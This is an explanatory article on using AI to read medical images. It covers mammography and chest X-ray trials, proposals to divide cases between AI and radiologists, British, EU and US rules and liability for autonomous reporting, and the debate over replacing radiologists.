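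Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They matter because they include the cancers that screening missed. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily explain the difference.

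Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been discovered within two years without AI. Some would have been found at a later screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have harmed the woman. The higher sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these cases, because finding even a harmless cancer at screening raises it. It is somewhat encouraging that the additional invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that about half of the additional cancers that had not yet invaded nearby tissue were high-grade, the more dangerous kind.

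These results are much better than those of older detection software in mammography. Today's networks are more accurate, but sorting the mammograms may also have helped. Cancer is far more common among mammograms with a score of 10, so the radiologists who read them are no longer looking for something very rare. The trial cannot separate this effect from that of the marks. It also took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, as Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain.

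The risk score is less informative about interval cancers, which matter most here. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but barely changed the second. Under MASAI's rule, only one reader would have examined the images of more than half of the women with interval cancers, although a second reader might not have seen anything either.

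Other studies have gone further in replacing radiologists with AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 past Norwegian examinations in which radiologists would have read only those the software classified as high-risk. This would have reduced their reading by about 70% but missed 2.7% of the cancers the screening programme had found.

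Software can also refer patients for a different test. In a trial described in Hall's *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (2026), AI selected women who had a high risk of cancer despite a clear mammogram. "Early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan. A larger trial of AI in breast screening began in England in November 2026 and is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

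### Checking finished reports

Software can also check the radiologist's work afterwards, so that its advice cannot bias the first reading. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One program looked for abnormalities in the image, another extracted the findings from the radiologist's report, and the system flagged any important abnormality that the report seemed to omit.

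The AI flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by its manufacturer, Oxipit, dismissed all but 47 of these. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 as missed findings that mattered to the patient: 25 lung nodules, 6 collapsed lungs and 4 cloudy areas in the lung. Of the other 12, seven were not clearly present, three were already known and unchanged, and two did not matter.

Only 1 flag in 151 was useful, but the Oxipit radiologist reviewed all the flags in less than five hours. That is under nine minutes for each confirmed error, which is little time to spend on finding a missed lung tumour.

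However, the Oxipit radiologist may have missed some real errors by working so quickly. The radiologist spent about three seconds on each X-ray, looking for something present in fewer than 1 in 100, and people often miss targets that rare. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 X-rays that the radiologist dismissed, so the system may have found more than 35 real errors. The arrangement also saves the hospital no reading time, because a radiologist has already read every X-ray.

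### Separate roles

In 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the 79-condition X-ray study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that radiologists and AI should stop doing the same task together. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes the three arrangements they propose. AI can go first, for example by summarising the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to write the report. The third option is to divide the cases, giving some to AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that this last option was the most promising.

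The main argument for giving radiologists and AI separate cases is that radiologists do not know when to trust AI, so they sometimes ignore good advice and sometimes accept bad advice. The Stanford X-ray experiment supports this argument. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded from it that a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or AI, not both, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better.

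The MASAI trial is evidence against strictly dividing cases between AI and radiologists. A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, with the software's marks available, and the results were better than without AI. A sharper division might have done better still, but the trial did not test that.

Others object to letting AI handle any case alone. *Beyond autonomy* also warns that experts defer to AI when it is wrong, but concludes that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that the American College of Radiology and RSNA made this request partly because doctors use the patient's context and notice secondary findings. That objection is weaker against systems that draft whole reports.

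Dividing cases also requires someone or something to decide which ones are simple. If the software sorts cases by its own confidence, a rare disease that looks normal will go to the AI. The order of work can cause problems too. If the AI goes first and leaves an earlier cancer out of its summary, the radiologist may misread the scan without knowing anything is missing.

A hospital can rely less on the software's confidence by dividing the work partly by type of examination and patient. Existing autonomous systems are already limited in this way. This would save less work than sorting every case by confidence, but the hospital could measure the software's error rate on each type of examination before handing that type over. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test their arrangements in real clinics, and for hospitals to publish the results.

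## Who requires a human, and on what grounds?

A British hospital could not lawfully let software alone report some X-rays and pass the rest to a radiologist. European and American rules also assume a human reader for most scans. The reasons differ, and some have little to do with how well the software performs.

### Britain's radiation rules

X-rays and CT scans expose patients to radiation, which slightly raises their risk of cancer. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R, therefore require a justification for every exposure and a recorded evaluation of the result. A patient whose scan nobody interpreted would take on that risk for no benefit.

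The evaluation is the job of an "operator", a person the employer has authorised to do it. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* classes software that helps interpret images as equipment, which "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding, and only a court could rule definitively. But the NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* also reserves the evaluation for trained people, and Nash and colleagues conclude that a human must be the final signatory. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) calls autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced".

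The trained person does not have to be a radiologist, and radiographers already report many British X-rays. IR(ME)R applies only to ionising radiation, so it does not require anyone to interpret an MRI scan, even though an MRI of the brain is usually harder to read than an X-ray of the wrist. It does cover X-rays for immigration checks, so a British visa centre could not automate its readings with software like that tested in the United Arab Emirates.

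### Automated decisions about patients

British data protection law separately limits automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old rules on 5 February 2026. The new rules cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and are made without "meaningful human involvement". An organisation may base such a decision on health data only if the person has given explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The person must also be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene.

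Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the reform as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. But the ban with exceptions remains for health data. Nash and colleagues suggest letting patients opt out of autonomous reports, but under the law's current text, a hospital relying on consent would have to obtain it first.

It is unclear whether a report that an X-ray is normal counts as a significant decision. The family doctor who receives it still decides what to do next, which might count as meaningful human involvement. But a doctor who never sees the image has little reason to question the report. Ministers can settle such cases by regulation, and the data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March.

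Britain may also change how it authorises medical AI. In September 2026 a national commission recommended that new models start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation based on their performance, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government promised a formal response. Authorisation alone would not make autonomous X-ray reports legal, because IR(ME)R would still require a human evaluation.

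### What the European Union asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Hospitals must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

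Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a person to check every result. A radiologist who monitored ChestLink and audited samples of its normal reports might therefore satisfy it.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under it, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a further proposal that would make medical device law the main framework for AI in medical devices. Article 14 may therefore never apply to these devices in its present form.

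Europe's radiation law may matter more for now. IR(ME)R partly implements a 2013 European directive that makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure, including evaluating its outcome. ChestLink's European certification allows its maker to sell it, but each country's radiation and medical laws determine whether a hospital can use it without a radiologist.

### How American categories assume a reader

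The FDA places each type of device in a category with a legal definition. Most of the definitions for radiology AI assume that a clinician will read the scan.

| Category | What the software does | Reader's role in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to a scan that may be urgent | Every scan stays in the queue for an ordinary reading |
| Detection | Marks places that may be abnormal | The software does not replace a qualified radiologist's review |
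| Detection and diagnosis | Marks findings and characterises them | The software does not replace a clinician's complete review |
| Retinal diagnosis | Screens photographs of the eye for disease | None |

The FDA created the retinal category when it authorised LumineticsCore. A company that wanted to sell software that reads X-rays without a human would probably need a new category too.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors, but software that analyses medical images is still a medical device by law. Palmer notes that companies cannot sell report-drafting systems until the FDA authorises them, even though a radiologist edits every draft.

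FDA authorisation alone would not let AI replace the radiologist, because states decide who may practise medicine. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell their patients that they use it. A federal law, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, also requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms.

### Who answers for a missed finding

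Suppose a report describes an X-ray as normal, but the patient had a small tumour. To get compensation in Britain or the United States, the patient generally has to prove negligence by showing that a competent radiologist would have noticed the tumour and that earlier treatment would have helped. A radiologist's signature gives the patient someone to sue, but many misses are not negligent.

If software issued the report alone, it would be less clear whom to sue. According to Nash and colleagues, manufacturers' instructions typically make the professional who uses the software responsible for every resulting decision. That is hard to apply when no professional has looked at the image. The Royal College of Radiologists lists several proposals, including making the manufacturer liable for autonomous use, either alone or jointly with the hospital or the government. It also wants a national discussion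 of when failing to use AI might be malpractice.

The British commission recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers specify each side's duties, and that patients have access to redress for substandard care, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

LumineticsCore's manufacturer accepts liability by contract, so someone can be held answerable without a human signature. But that liability covers only one disease, and a company that accepted liability for anything visible on a chest X-ray would take on a much larger and less predictable risk.

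A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so patients can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving negligence. A missed finding is not necessarily a defect, though, because software advertised as 95% sensitive is working as described if it misses 1 case in 20.

Requiring a signature can also put the blame on someone who had little chance of preventing the error. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, warns that having a human in the loop can become superficial governance, with a person responsible in name only. Reviewers often miss the software's mistakes, but a radiologist who signed hundreds of AI drafts a day would still be the one patients sued.

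### What insurers and public payers cover

According to the law firm Reed Smith, insurers and regulators have been reluctant to let software produce diagnostic reports without human oversight, and payment is often available only for tools that assist a doctor.

Medicare pays separately for taking an X-ray and for interpreting it, and it pays for the interpretation only if a physician personally does it. A hospital that let software read the X-ray would therefore lose the interpretation fee. But Medicare has had a national payment rate for the autonomous eye test since 2022, so payers can adapt when a system is authorised and has a clear use.

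The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises Britain's NHS on which treatments and tests are worth paying for. In 2023 it assessed AI for analysing chest X-rays of family doctors' patients with suspected lung cancer. It recommended new use only in research or with funding from outside the core NHS budget, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals*. Hospitals that already had the software could keep using it, but "only alongside clinician review", as AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays* reports.

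### Katz's proposal and the replies

Mitchell Katz, a physician, runs New York City's 11 public hospitals. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said on 25 March 2026, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. In breast screening, for example, AI would read the mammograms first and radiologists would check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He asked other hospital chiefs why they shouldn't push New York State to allow this. Federal mammography law would also have to change.

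David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, told the same panel that AI's negative results were wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. That would be much lower than the rate in the standard arm of the MASAI trial, where about 18 in 10,000 women who were not recalled had an interval cancer. Lubarsky may have been counting something else, such as cancers that a radiologist could see on the same mammogram.

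Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Some harm is certain when scans are read on a large scale, but radiologists miss cancers too, and Suhail gave no figures to show that AI would miss more. The Doctors Council (2026), a union whose members work in Katz's hospitals, asked management to "value healers over algorithms".

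In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Rishi Seth, a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, argues that removing the radiologist leaves no one accountable for the diagnosis, because software vendors disclaim responsibility, and so shifts the risk to patients. This is a strong objection under current law. But patients already bear the medical risk of a missed tumour whoever reads the scan, and a contract or a new law could give them someone to claim compensation from. Seth also expects autonomous interpretation to become viable eventually.

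Radiologists also dispute the savings. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, said that radiology labour accounts for less than 1% of its $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, under 8% of the $1.2 billion deficit that the department expects within four years. This weakens the financial argument for replacement, but a hospital that cannot recruit a radiologist still needs another way to get its scans read.

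### When patients wait for the human

Nash and colleagues put the number of British X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report at about 330,000, and the shortfall of radiologists at 30%, close to the figure in the Royal College of Radiologists' latest census. In England, nearly a million scan results took more than a month in 2025, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. The College notes that NHS England aims for no report to take longer than four weeks.

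Some patients probably died because of the delays, though these figures do not show how many. A late report can delay surgery, and in 2020 Timothy Hanna and colleagues pooled studies of cancer treatment and found that each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. If 100,000 of the waiting X-rays were like those in the Sheffield study, about 1,300 would show a lung cancer.

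Hospitals can shorten the wait for many of these patients without removing the human. Suppose 10,000 X-rays are waiting and radiologists read 250 a day, so the last patient waits 40 days. If software moves the 1,500 most suspicious X-rays to the front, radiologists will finish those in six days.

Sorting is not enough if the shortage is permanent. If 300 new X-rays arrive each day and the radiologists still read 250, the queue grows by 50 a day, and requiring a human to read every X-ray would leave some patients with no reading. Software that cleared 32% of new X-rays on its own, as in the earlier example, would leave about 200 a day for the radiologists, and the queue would shrink.

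Using AI to clear normal chest X-rays would not end Britain's shortage of radiologists. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, so clearing 32% of them would remove about 13% of examinations from radiologists' workload. It would save a smaller share of their time, because CT and MRI scans take longer to read.

### Where there is no radiologist

Some clinics in poor countries have an X-ray machine but nobody trained to interpret the images. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended that software may replace human readers when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis.

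Suppose 10,000 people have an X-ray and 1% of them have tuberculosis. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% would flag 90 of the 100 people with the disease and 2,970 of the 9,900 without it. Laboratory tests on those 3,060 people would identify nearly all the false alarms. If a clinic had nobody to read the X-rays and didn't use the software, it would have to test all 10,000 people or miss many of the cases. The software would not report a lung tumour, but nobody at that clinic would have reported it either.

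The argument is weaker in New York, where patients already have radiologists. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital group that serves many poor patients, told Katz's panel that replacing radiologists with AI would be "a game-changer". Seth worries that expanding access this way could lower the standard of care. If only hospitals like Scott's removed the radiologist, poorer patients would bear most of the risk. Hospitals could instead pay radiologists elsewhere to read the scans, as British hospitals already do, but the cost has doubled since 2021.

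### The suspicion of self-interest

Radiologists benefit from rules that require radiologists, and they are also the main experts on whether those rules are necessary. Their reaction to Katz did not dispel the suspicion that self-interest affects their judgment. Brunner joked that he and his colleagues had "pulled our pitchforks out from underneath our reading stations".

The Royal College of Radiologists has called for an urgent rollout of AI in the NHS, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Half of Brits unfamiliar with AI in NHS*. This only partly answers the charge that radiologists are protecting their jobs, because the College wants AI for administration and clinical support, which do not threaten those jobs. NICE's insistence on clinician review is a more persuasive defence, because NICE has strong reason to save the NHS money. British radiologists also have little reason to fear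 unemployment at present, given the shortage.

On the other side, hospital chiefs want lower costs and AI companies want customers. These interests don't show who is right about safety. A better test is a trial that compares autonomous readings with what patients would otherwise get.

### What the public wants

In a poll commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported some use of AI in radiology, provided there was enough clinical oversight. Only 5% endorsed autonomous AI, according to Nash and colleagues. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report*, which was independent of the College, similarly found much more caution about AI that influences diagnosis than about administrative uses.

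The commission heard from more than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and companies. Its research partner, the Health Foundation, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants made accuracy their top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI.

People might accept less oversight if they had to choose between an AI report today and a radiologist's report in five weeks. The participants' two demands could also conflict, because humans who review the output of very accurate software may add more errors than they remove. Regulators would then have to find out whether the public wanted a human for accuracy or for other reasons, such as having someone to question and hold responsible.
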